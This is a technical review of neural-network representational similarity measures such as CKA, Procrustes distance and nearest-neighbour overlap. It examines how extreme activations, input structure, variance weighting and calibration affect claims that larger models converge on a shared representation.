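### Moving CKA without changing what a network does

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far one can lower CKA by moving some of the inputs. Start with two identical representations and shift a share ρ of the inputs in one of them, all by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

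ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (average ‖x‖²) × √PR

Here ‖x‖ is an input's distance from the overall average before the shift, m is the average position of the shifted inputs relative to that average, and PR is the effective dimension of the original representation. The direction of the shift makes no difference.

If only one input moves, and it started at a typical distance from the average, CKA approaches √PR/(n − 1), the chance baseline for comparing the original with a layer of effective dimension 1. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 40, this limit is about 0.0006, even though 9,999 rows are unchanged.

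Such a shift has no effect on the next layer if it is perpendicular to that layer's weights. Davari and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 training images and the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They fitted linear boundaries between the classes, then shifted the representations of some images in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted representations dropped to nearly 0, yet the same linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both. Shifting the representation of a single image had the same effect, but only at a much greater distance.

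They also changed CKA by training networks further, with an objective that rewarded keeping the original outputs while moving the layer-by-layer CKA scores toward a chosen pattern. This gave wide ResNet-34 networks the CKA pattern of a thin one with little change in accuracy. They could also make a network's first and last layers look similar under CKA. In one network where all the layers had come to look similar, they found that training had moved a group of images from one class away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

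These changes were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them. But the dominant images in ResNets show that ordinary training can produce something similar. The wide-to-thin experiment also shows that models of two sizes don't necessarily behave differently just because their CKA patterns differ.

Other similarity measures can have the same weakness. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) perturbs 2% of the points in a representation and compares the result with the original. As the perturbation grows, both CKA and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (the share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common) fall to near zero. The result for neighbours is surprising, because moving 2% of points far away should leave most other points with the same neighbours. The paper may define nearness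 by inner products, which would make a very distant point count as close to about half of the others. The paper's own measures use only the order of similarities, which limits how much a few outliers can change the score.

### Massive activations in language models

The massive activations of language models can have the same effect as blue backgrounds. They typically occur on the first token of a text or on delimiters such as full stops. Their values hardly change from one text to another but differ enormously between tokens, so their effect on CKA depends on which tokens are used as rows of the table.

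Massive activations often grow with model size within a family. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. The ratio was 83 at 14 million parameters, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. It rose steeply up to 1 billion parameters, levelled off and rose again beyond 6 billion. The extreme values were absent before training, so a baseline with random weights cannot correct for them.

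A rough calculation shows that this could make large models look more similar to each other than small ones. Suppose each text has 100 tokens, every token supplies a row, and one coordinate has the extreme value on first tokens only. Suppose also that the other activations are Gaussian with an effective dimension of 40. Two models that share only this coordinate would have a CKA of about 0.70 if they were like Pythia-14M, and above 0.999 if they were like Pythia-12B. The higher CKA would not be evidence of convergence with size, because the models share only a marker of which tokens come first. Leaving out the first token of each text would remove the effect.

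Averaging over all tokens in a text can instead make a coordinate depend on the text's length. If the coordinate is 3,200 at the first token and near zero at the others, its average is about 64 for a text of 50 tokens and 32 for a text of 100. CKA may then partly reflect that both models were given the same long and short texts. Using only the last token avoids the first-token effect, but texts that end in a full stop may still have very different values from those that don't.

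*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 models from eight newer families. In Qwen2.5, the largest activation rose from 7,968 in the 1.5B model to 30,848 in the 32B model. In Gemma 3, it rose from 245,760 in the 4B model to 696,320 in the 27B model. In Gemma 2, however, it was lower in the 9B model than in the 2B model.

Differences between families were much larger, at nearly four orders of magnitude for models of similar size. Qwen3-32B peaked at 35,328, while a version with 30 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token peaked at 1,512. Further training can also raise the peak, which grew in one model from 7,648 to 10,240 as the training data increased from 5 trillion to 20 trillion tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also cites evidence that outlier coordinates depend on training conditions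 and are not an inherent product of size.

The absolute size of the peak activation can exaggerate the effect of model size on CKA, because CKA doesn't change when all activations grow by the same factor. In the layers that Chen and colleagues list, the peak was about 570 times the median of the same token's activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and about 2,600 times the median in both the 7B and 32B models. The peak itself was larger in the 32B model than in the 7B model, although the ratio was about the same.

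Massive activations can also make layers within a model look alike. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the representation of the token that carries them stays highly consistent across the layers after they emerge. CKA between those layers could therefore be high even if the other tokens change a lot, as in the ResNet blocks. Variance also becomes less evenly spread in the middle layers (a drop in entropy), and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations as the main cause. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also found the largest values in the middle layers, so comparisons at half depth are especially vulnerable to this effect.

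A single large coordinate can also dominate cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two rows, if the researcher doesn't centre the activations first. Suppose two rows have unrelated ordinary activations, each of length 10, and one more coordinate that equals 50 in both. Their cosine similarity is 2,500/2,600, or 0.96, but without the extra coordinate it would be 0. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in every language model tested. Correcting for these coordinates made the scores match human judgements of word similarity better and removed the apparent decline in representation quality in later layers.

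These coordinates did not dominate the models' behaviour to the same degree. This is compatible with earlier work, cited by Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, in which removing massive activations made models fail but replacing them with their average values preserved the models' function. The models seem to need the activations' large average value, but how the activations vary between texts matters little. Replacing extreme values with their average is therefore a gentler correction than deleting them. Such choices can affect conclusions about size, since Shi and colleagues report that the trend in calibrated CKA depends on preprocessing and on taking the maximum over layers.

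### When the inputs make networks look alike

Two networks can also look similar because some of the inputs already resemble each other. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, and their representations will usually still be similar after a few layers, whatever the weights are.

In an extreme example from *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random ResNets by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained one, then compared their first layers on 20 CIFAR-10 images. CKA was 0.99 for the random pair, but only 0.95 for a trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10.

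Davari and colleagues found a similar effect with three networks: one trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, one trained to memorise random labels, and one untrained. CKA between the networks' early layers was high, although their filters looked completely different and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful.

Cui and colleagues correct for the inputs by regression:

1. Compute a Gram matrix K⁰ from the inputs themselves, such as the pixels of each image.
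2. For each network, find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits the network's Gram matrix, and subtract it.
3. Set any negative eigenvalues of the remainder to zero and rescale it, so that it is a valid Gram matrix again.
4. Compute CKA between the two remainders.

In their example, the correction lowers the random pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher.

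If all the matrices are centred, and leaving aside the eigenvalue step, the corrected score is a partial correlation:

(c − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where c is the CKA between the networks and r₁ and r₂ are each network's CKA with the inputs. If both networks have a CKA of 0.9 with the inputs and share nothing else, their CKA with each other is 0.81 and the corrected score is 0. If their CKA with each other is 0.95, the corrected score is 0.74.

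The formula also shows how input structure could make CKA change with model size. Suppose two small networks each have a CKA of 0.9 with the inputs, two large ones each have 0.6, and neither pair has anything else in common. The small pair then has a CKA of 0.81 and the large pair 0.36. This difference would come entirely from the large networks' lower similarity to the inputs, but it could be mistaken for evidence that networks generally become less alike as they grow.

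Cui and colleagues tested whether the correction helps CKA tell related networks from random ones. They compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, which should have similar early layers, and counted how many pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over the eight blocks of layers, CKA detected 24% of the pairs and the corrected version 50%. The gain was smaller, from 41% to 51%, when the random networks had the trained network's weights in shuffled order. In the last four blocks, both versions detected almost none of the pairs.

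They also tested a language model, XLM-RoBERTa, after further training on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. They expected the model to stay closer to its original version when the training language was more similar to English. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 for CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version. The improvement is large but rests on only four languages.

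The correction assumes that input similarity has a linear effect on a layer's Gram matrix, and Cui and colleagues note that this may not hold in deeper layers. The correction can also remove similarity that the networks have learned. If both networks group images by colour because colour helps to classify them, the regression attributes the resulting similarity to the inputs and removes it.

Random networks don't always look alike. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026), trained encoders are 30 to 100 times as similar to each other as their randomly initialised counterparts, so input structure could explain very little of the trained encoders' similarity. Because the contribution of input structure varies so much with the layer and the data, CKA needs untrained baselines, just as probes do.

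## Which real differences between small and large models can these measures hide?

CKA can miss a difference between two networks even when there are no extreme inputs and chance doesn't raise the score, because it weights each direction in a layer's activations by its variance. A feature that only the larger network has may account for very little variance and still strongly affect what the network does.

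### A feature that barely changes the score

If a larger network has both coordinates from the table in the first section, with city at ±2 and truth at ±1, and a smaller network has only the city coordinate, their CKA is 0.97. But a linear probe for truth is always right on the larger network and right half the time on the smaller one.

When both networks have the same features as principal components, CKA reduces to

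Σ λᵢκᵢ / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ κᵢ²)

where λᵢ and κᵢ are the variances of feature i in the two networks. Here that is 16/√(17 × 16). Because the variances are squared, truth contributes only 1 of the 17 under the root.

An older measure, Procrustes distance, rotates one representation until its rows lie as close as possible to the other's, and reports the distance that remains. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, also use a version that runs from 0 to 1. In the same simple case it equals

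Σ √(λᵢκᵢ) / √(Σ λᵢ × Σ κᵢ)

so the variances are no longer squared, and weak features count for more. The next table compares the measures with unlimited inputs.

| Smaller network | Larger network | CKA | CCA (average ρ²) | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | City, and truth at ±1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| City | City, and truth at ±0.2 | 0.99995 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| City | City, and 20 features with 5% of its variance each | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
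| City, and another feature at ±1 | City, and truth at ±1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the third row, half of the larger network's variance belongs to features that the smaller one lacks, yet CKA is still 0.98. CCA does not reflect the difference at all in the first three rows, because it averages over only as many correlations as the narrower layer has columns. If the larger network contains everything in the smaller one, the score is 1 regardless of what else the larger network contains. In the last row, the smaller network has a second column that matches nothing in the larger one, and CCA drops to 0.50.

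Weighting by variance can also make equivalent networks look different. Suppose two networks have the same two features, but one has ten copies of the first and the other has ten copies of the second. An unpenalised linear probe does equally well on both networks, but their CKA is only 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that such duplication alone can reduce CKA to zero. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that adding enough noise to one of two identical representations also lowers CKA, to roughly √(k/n) or less, where k is the number of original dimensions and n is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(k/n) is about 0.1.

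### How much can one delete before the score changes?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the measures on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 coordinates. They removed the principal components of its last layer one at a time, weakest first, and compared the rest with the original layer. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the score by more than retraining the model from a different random start would. They also trained a linear probe for sentiment on the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance is 50%.

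| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detects the deletion, the probe has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. So if a smaller model had only the strongest 3% of a larger model's components, CKA might rate the two at least as similar as two training runs of the same model.

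PWCCA looks best in this test but does badly in another. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different random starts than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish the corresponding layer in another model from layers only three steps away. Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers to do so.

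Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive tests with a more general one. They collected many representations, took the best-performing one as a reference, and checked whether greater distance from it went with a greater difference in performance. The table gives the rank correlations for language models. The third row covers sentence pairs whose shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other.

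| What varies between representations | Performance measure | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining run | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Deleted components and pretraining run | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading pairs | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
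| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

CKA does slightly better than the other measures when the layers vary, and clearly worse when weak components are missing. The 100 fine-tuned models did about equally well on ordinary data, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. In the last layer, CKA's correlation with accuracy on these pairs was 0.19, compared with 0.57 for PWCCA, though CKA did as well as the other measures in the middle layers. None of the measures did well in the last two rows, and for image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures the correlations were only about 0.06.

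These results rule out CKA as a general test of whether two models behave alike. They are weaker evidence about differences in size, because each benchmark used models of a single size. Deleting weak components reasonably imitates a smaller model that lacks weak features, but a real smaller model also differs in other ways, some of which might change the score.

Weak components can also matter to a model's own output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 hold 90% of the variance after the third block. Projecting the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the 8 strongest directions kept about 95% of the variance but gave a perplexity of 3,441. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. It was still 145 with 256 directions and about 99.9% of the variance. CKA between the original activations and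 the 8-direction version would be above 0.999 after the third block. The test is harsh, since it damages several blocks in a row and the later ones were never trained on such input. But it shows that CKA can be very close to 1 even when the altered model can no longer predict text.

Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until it scored highly against recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, where the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion, CKA came close to 1 while a decoder still told the two conditions apart less well from the optimised data than from the recordings. With a simpler, two-dimensional target, the optimised data matched the weaker component much later under CKA than under Procrustes similarity. No fixed score counted as good, because for a single dataset the score at which the optimised data contained most of the task information ranged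 from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

### Simple features take up more variance

All this would matter less if a feature's variance reflected its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this by training small networks to use two features in the same role. The networks had to report two properties of a string of binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings, using a linear classifier for each on the same last hidden layer.

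*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy property nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. Both features were causally active. Moving the activations along either feature's direction changed the network's answers about that property but not about the other, and the hard feature required a smaller shift to change the answers.

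Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy property first, and its variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap seems to come from the number of ways to compute the hard property, since each way spreads the variance over different intermediate results. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first and also counted the variance due to any pattern of the four inputs. A property present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

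The bias does not always favour the simple feature. Ordinary convolutional networks gave more variance to an object's colour than to its shape. ResNets did the opposite when the image contained one object, even though they also learned colour first. In the small networks, combining some optimisers with dropout also reversed the bias by the end of training. Transformers gave more variance to features they had to output earlier.

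Lampinen and colleagues also compared networks using representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between inputs in one network with those in another. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained on the easy property alone, and very different from one trained on the hard property alone. A rough calculation gives a similar result for CKA. Suppose the easy feature is one direction with 50% of the variance, the hard feature is another with 5%, and the rest is spread across too many directions to affect the result. The network's CKA is then 0.995 with a network that has only the easy direction, and 0.10 with one that has only the hard direction.

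### What this means for comparing sizes

If a small model computes only the easy features and a large one also computes the hard ones, their similarity score could still be close to 1. This case is plausible, since Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models learn rarer features that smaller ones lack, and rare or complex features received little variance in these experiments. The two models may not even have learned the features they share. In the task above, a linear probe could read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

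The experiments do not show that the bias grows with size. Width had little effect on it, but deeper networks tended to have a larger gap between easy and hard features. If that held for large models, deeper ones would look more alike simply because easy features dominate their scores more. But Lampinen and colleagues used toy networks and synthetic data, and they say the biases could differ in large models.

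They also do not claim that comparing representations is useless. A network trained on both properties resembles the easy-only network because the two compute some of the same things. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues argue that the biases make a complete understanding harder to reach, and they doubt that a new measure alone would solve the problem. Cosine distance, which depends less directly on variance, gave similar results. Ignoring variance altogether would create another bias, because most directions in a layer may be noise. In their example, the last hidden layer has 64 coordinates but only two directions that can affect the two outputs, so a measure that treats every direction equally would give those two about 3% of the weight.

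Interventions help only partly, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found, often with methods that favour high-variance features. An intervention can confirm that such a feature matters, but it cannot rule out other features that matter.

### Similarity as the average agreement of probes

Probes and similarity scores seem to be separate kinds of evidence, but Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA and CCA can both be derived from linear probes. Let X be a centred table of activations with n rows, and let z hold one target number for each input. The best readout Xw uses the weights w that maximise

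(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards a readout that aligns with the target, and the second penalises large weights by an amount that depends on the matrix G. The solution is w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz.

If G is the identity matrix, the weights are proportional to Xᵀz. For two equally large classes with targets +1 and −1, the weights are therefore proportional to the difference between the class averages, the probe that Li and Kim used for grammaticality. If G is the covariance matrix of X, the result is ordinary least squares.

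Now find the best readout of the same target from a second network, multiply the two readouts input by input, and add up the products. Average this sum over random targets that are uncorrelated between inputs and have equal variance, such as labels decided by coin tosses. Finally, divide by the square root of the product of the two averages obtained by comparing each network with itself. With the identity matrix, the result is exactly linear CKA. With the covariance matrix and two layers of equal width, it is the average squared canonical correlation. (For layers of unequal width, this way of normalising gives 0.71 instead of 1 in the first three rows of the opening table if the larger layer has two columns, and less if it has more.)

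CKA is therefore an average over probes for arbitrary, mostly meaningless labellings, and it can be high even if the networks disagree completely on one that someone cares about. In the opening example, ignoring a common factor, both networks give readouts of ±16 when the target is the city. When the target is truth, the larger network gives ±4 and the smaller one gives 0 for every sentence. The truth readouts are so small that they contribute little to the average, and CKA is still 0.97.

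Procrustes distance gives a somewhat stronger guarantee. Harvey and colleagues prove that if it is small, with suitable scaling, the readouts must be close on average. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two similarity matrices is concentrated in a few directions. This fits the 20 weak features in the opening table, which lower Procrustes similarity to 0.71 but leave CKA at 0.98. Cloos and colleagues also found, in one dataset, that high Procrustes similarity implied high CKA but not the reverse. But Procrustes similarity is still an average, and a single feature at ±0.2 lowers it by only 0.005.

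*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees similarity on every task derived from the input, but it defines representational similarity by the task of reconstructing the entire input. This is consistent with the example above because that condition is much stronger than a high CKA. The smaller network would fail it because it has lost the information about truth.

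Similarity and function may be more closely related in practice than these examples suggest. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that either can occur without the other in two-layer linear networks. But they also find that networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task. How far this applies to large language models is unknown.

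### Where probes miss the same features

CKA amounts to an average over linear probes, so like them it can miss information that a network holds in a nonlinear form. Homomorphic encryption, an extreme case that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, proves that a system can use information that no linear probe can find. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and a linear readout of the computer's internal states would reveal nothing about those numbers. Nobody suggests that language models work this way.

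Low variance can also make some probes fail. Suppose truth has 5% of the variance of an unrelated city feature, and a researcher trains a difference-of-averages probe on 100 sentences, half of them true. By chance, the true sentences will include slightly more or fewer from one city than the false ones. Because the city feature varies so much more, this small imbalance affects the probe more than truth does in about 62% of such samples. In those samples, the probe sorts the sentences by city and gets half of them wrong, which brings its average accuracy across all samples to about 69%. CKA with a network that lacks the truth feature would be 0.999. A researcher might take the high CKA and mediocre probe score as two independent signs that the larger network hardly represents truth, although both result from the feature's low variance.

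With 10,000 sentences, the imbalance becomes negligible and the same probe is right every time. In this example, an unpenalised least-squares probe would find the feature with only 100 sentences, though in a real layer with thousands of coordinates it could also fit noise.

Harvey and colleagues suggest that a researcher interested in a particular property compare two networks' readouts on chosen targets instead of averaging over arbitrary labellings. They also derive the labellings on which two networks agree most and least, which are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the two similarity tables. In the opening example, the agreement is complete for the city and zero for truth. Reporting both numbers would reveal the difference that a CKA of 0.97 hides, but a researcher would find it only by already knowing to test for truth or by looking at the labellings with the least agreement.

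## Do larger models converge on the same representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one scene, and larger, more capable models recover more of the scene. This is the best-known claim that models become more alike as they grow. Whether the data support it depends on the similarity measure, the number of inputs, the choice of layers and the treatment of extreme activations.

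### Shared neighbours

The main evidence comes from mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which compares the k other inputs closest to each input in one network with the k closest in the other. The score is the share of these k neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. To compare a language model with a vision model, Huh and colleagues give the vision model images from Wikipedia and the language model the captions of those images.

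In the four-sentence table, the nearest neighbour of every sentence is the other sentence about the same city. In the copy with the two Spain sentences swapped, "Paris is in France" is closest to "Rome is in Spain", and the overlap for k = 1 is 0. Any shuffle of the rows pairs the sentences in one of three ways. A third of the shuffles therefore give an overlap of 1 and the rest give 0, so the average is 1/3.

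The average overlap after shuffling is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, because each neighbour in one network has that chance of also being a neighbour in the other. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is 0.0098. This average doesn't depend on width or effective dimension, which makes overlap much safer than CKA for comparing models of different sizes.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other. Models that solved more of the tasks in a standard benchmark shared more neighbours, while the representations of weaker models varied more. Between language and vision models, this overlap rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicts text. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, also did better on common-sense and mathematics questions.

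Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why larger models might converge. First, fewer representations suit a model that has to solve many tasks. Second, a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models, which would leave them fewer solutions to differ on. They also say convergence is limited because different senses carry different information, as when touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

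The overlap is low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. This is 14 times the chance level, but the two models are still far from having the same representation. The paper also notes that Huh and colleagues saw only a weak trend with CKA, so the original case for the hypothesis rested mostly on neighbour overlap.

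### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić wanted to know how much of these trends is chance. Like Huh and colleagues, they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Their calibration therefore applies to that maximum:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers with the inputs correctly matched, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same new order in all of its layers. Recompute every pair and again keep the highest score.
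3. Repeat step 2 several hundred times.
4. Sort all these scores together with s, and find the value that only 5% of them exceed. This is the threshold τ.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

The last formula leaves a perfect score at 1, and for a single pair of layers it can also remove the effect of chance. In the approximation used earlier for CKA, chance turns a true value of c into (c + p/n)/(1 + p/n), where p is the effective dimension of both layers. If τ equals that pair's chance baseline, step 5 recovers c exactly.

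Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated models with unrelated layers, each eight times as wide as the number of inputs. The highest CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, but the calibrated score did not. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation, because the maximum selects pairs that score high by chance.

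They then applied it to 204 pairs of real models, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability rank.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (four vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
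| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They found a similar pattern between language models and video models. They propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on overall geometry. They see it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not hold.

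The results are less clear-cut than the two names suggest. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and all 204 pairs of models remained significantly more similar than chance under both CKA and neighbour overlap. The dispute is therefore about whether overall similarity grows with capability. The trend in neighbour overlap unsurprisingly survived calibration, because the chance level is 0.0098 for every pair of models, so calibration subtracts nearly the same small amount from every score. The trend's survival shows that chance does not explain it, but doesn't show that neighbourhoods converge while the rest of the geometry does not.

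Gröger and colleagues add that models match on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They tested this with a version of CKA in which two inputs a distance D apart have similarity exp(−D²/2σ²). At the narrowest setting, σ = 0.1, calibrated scores were about zero.

I doubt this setting could have detected any agreement. On the same kind of data, Koepke and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2. For rows of length 1, that means D² = 0.4, and the formula gives a similarity of about two in a billion. Every input is then similar only to itself, and shuffling the inputs doesn't change this. The results at σ = 0.5 are more informative: the models agreed more than expected by chance, and calibrated scores rose with capability at first, then levelled off and fell slightly.

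### Which baseline does calibration subtract?

In an October 2026 reply, Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend can disappear because of how the maximum is calibrated. CKA's chance baseline depends on effective dimension, so it differs between layers. After a shuffle, the highest score comes from the layers with the highest baseline, which may not be the layers that match best.

In BLOOMZ, for example, a family of language models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, the best real matches mostly involve late layers, but at most sizes the highest baseline is in the first two layers. From the smallest model to the largest, the average highest score rises from 0.336 to 0.384. The threshold rises by about as much, from 0.135 to 0.184, so the calibrated score hardly changes, from about 0.23 to 0.25. The threshold for the best-matching layers stays between 0.107 and 0.121. If we instead use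 a threshold of 0.115 at both sizes, the calibrated score rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

The right threshold depends on the question. A test of whether two models have any matching layers should compare the highest score with the highest score after shuffling, as Gröger and colleagues do. But a comparison of how well the best layers match at different model sizes should not subtract a baseline computed from other layers.

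Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis in four model families. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and score within a family, averaged over the 17 vision models. The first four columns of numbers use the best pair of layers, and the last two use fixed layers. The scores are calibrated in every column of numbers except the first.

| Family | CKA, uncalibrated | CKA | Debiased CKA | Neighbour overlap | CKA, middle layer | CKA, last layer |
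|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (5 sizes) | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 (3 sizes) | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 sizes) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia (7 sizes) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibration removes or reverses the CKA trend in the three families where chance scores grow at least as fast as the actual score. Between LLaMA-1 7B and 30B, the highest score rises by 0.014 and the threshold rises by 0.033, so the calibrated score falls. In Pythia, the threshold grows much more slowly than the score, and the trend remains. Debiased CKA has a chance baseline of zero in every layer, so calibration subtracts almost nothing and changes its trend by at most 0.06.

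The LLaMA-1 results count against the idea that calibration merely subtracts the wrong baseline. The highest baselines and the best matches are both in late layers, and subtracting the best pair's own threshold still gives a trend of −0.91. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the trend would stay positive if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it was −0.88. Debiased CKA also falls with model size, with a trend of −0.38 even before calibration. So the rise in ordinary CKA for LLaMA-1's best layers seems to come from chance, as Gröger and colleagues would expect.

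Another prediction failed in Pythia. Shi and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.03. However, their account of the threshold correctly predicted, from the uncalibrated scores, which of two Pythia models would score higher after calibration in 352 of 357 comparisons. It made no prediction in the other five.

They also disagree with Gröger and colleagues about the role of depth. On real models, searching many pairs of layers raised the average shuffled maximum by only about 0.00006 above the highest baseline of any single pair. A single layer with a high effective dimension matters far more than the number of layers.

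The two groups' measurements do not fully agree either. Pooling 187 pairs of models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration lowers the correlation between CKA and capability rank from 0.50 to 0.40, a much smaller drop than the other group's, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at 0.51. The drop for CKA was 0.10 larger than the drop for overlap, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.02 to 0.24, so their data do not establish that CKA loses more than overlap does. Their collection lacks the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model, the largest in that family, which may explain some of the disagreement between the groups.

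The results for debiased CKA are harder to reconcile. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues, using the same estimator, found 0.37 before calibration and 0.36 after. Chance barely affects debiased CKA with 1,024 inputs, so it is hard to see how calibration could remove a correlation of 0.65. Shi and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

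### Fixed layers, fewer components and clipping

Comparing fixed layers avoids taking a maximum over layers. In all four families, calibrated CKA still rises with size at both the middle layer and the last one. This is the best evidence that convergence in overall geometry has not disappeared, but LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, and three scores have a one-in-six probability of being in increasing order by chance. Width and depth also grow with size in both of these families. In LLaMA-1, the larger models match vision models better at the middle and last layers but not at their best layers, so whether they "converge" depends on which layers are compared.

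To test whether width causes the trend, Shi and colleagues reduced every model to its 128 strongest principal components. In BLOOMZ, they measured how far CKA lies above its shuffled average. The trend stayed at 0.70 at the middle layer and changed from 0.92 to 0.85 at the last. Extra columns therefore do not produce it. (The decision rule they had fixed in advance labelled this outcome a "genuine global loss", a label they reject because the trend was still there.)

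Gröger and colleagues found that the threshold rises with width in two families of vision models, with a correlation of 0.88. Both results can hold if effective dimension also rises with width in those families.

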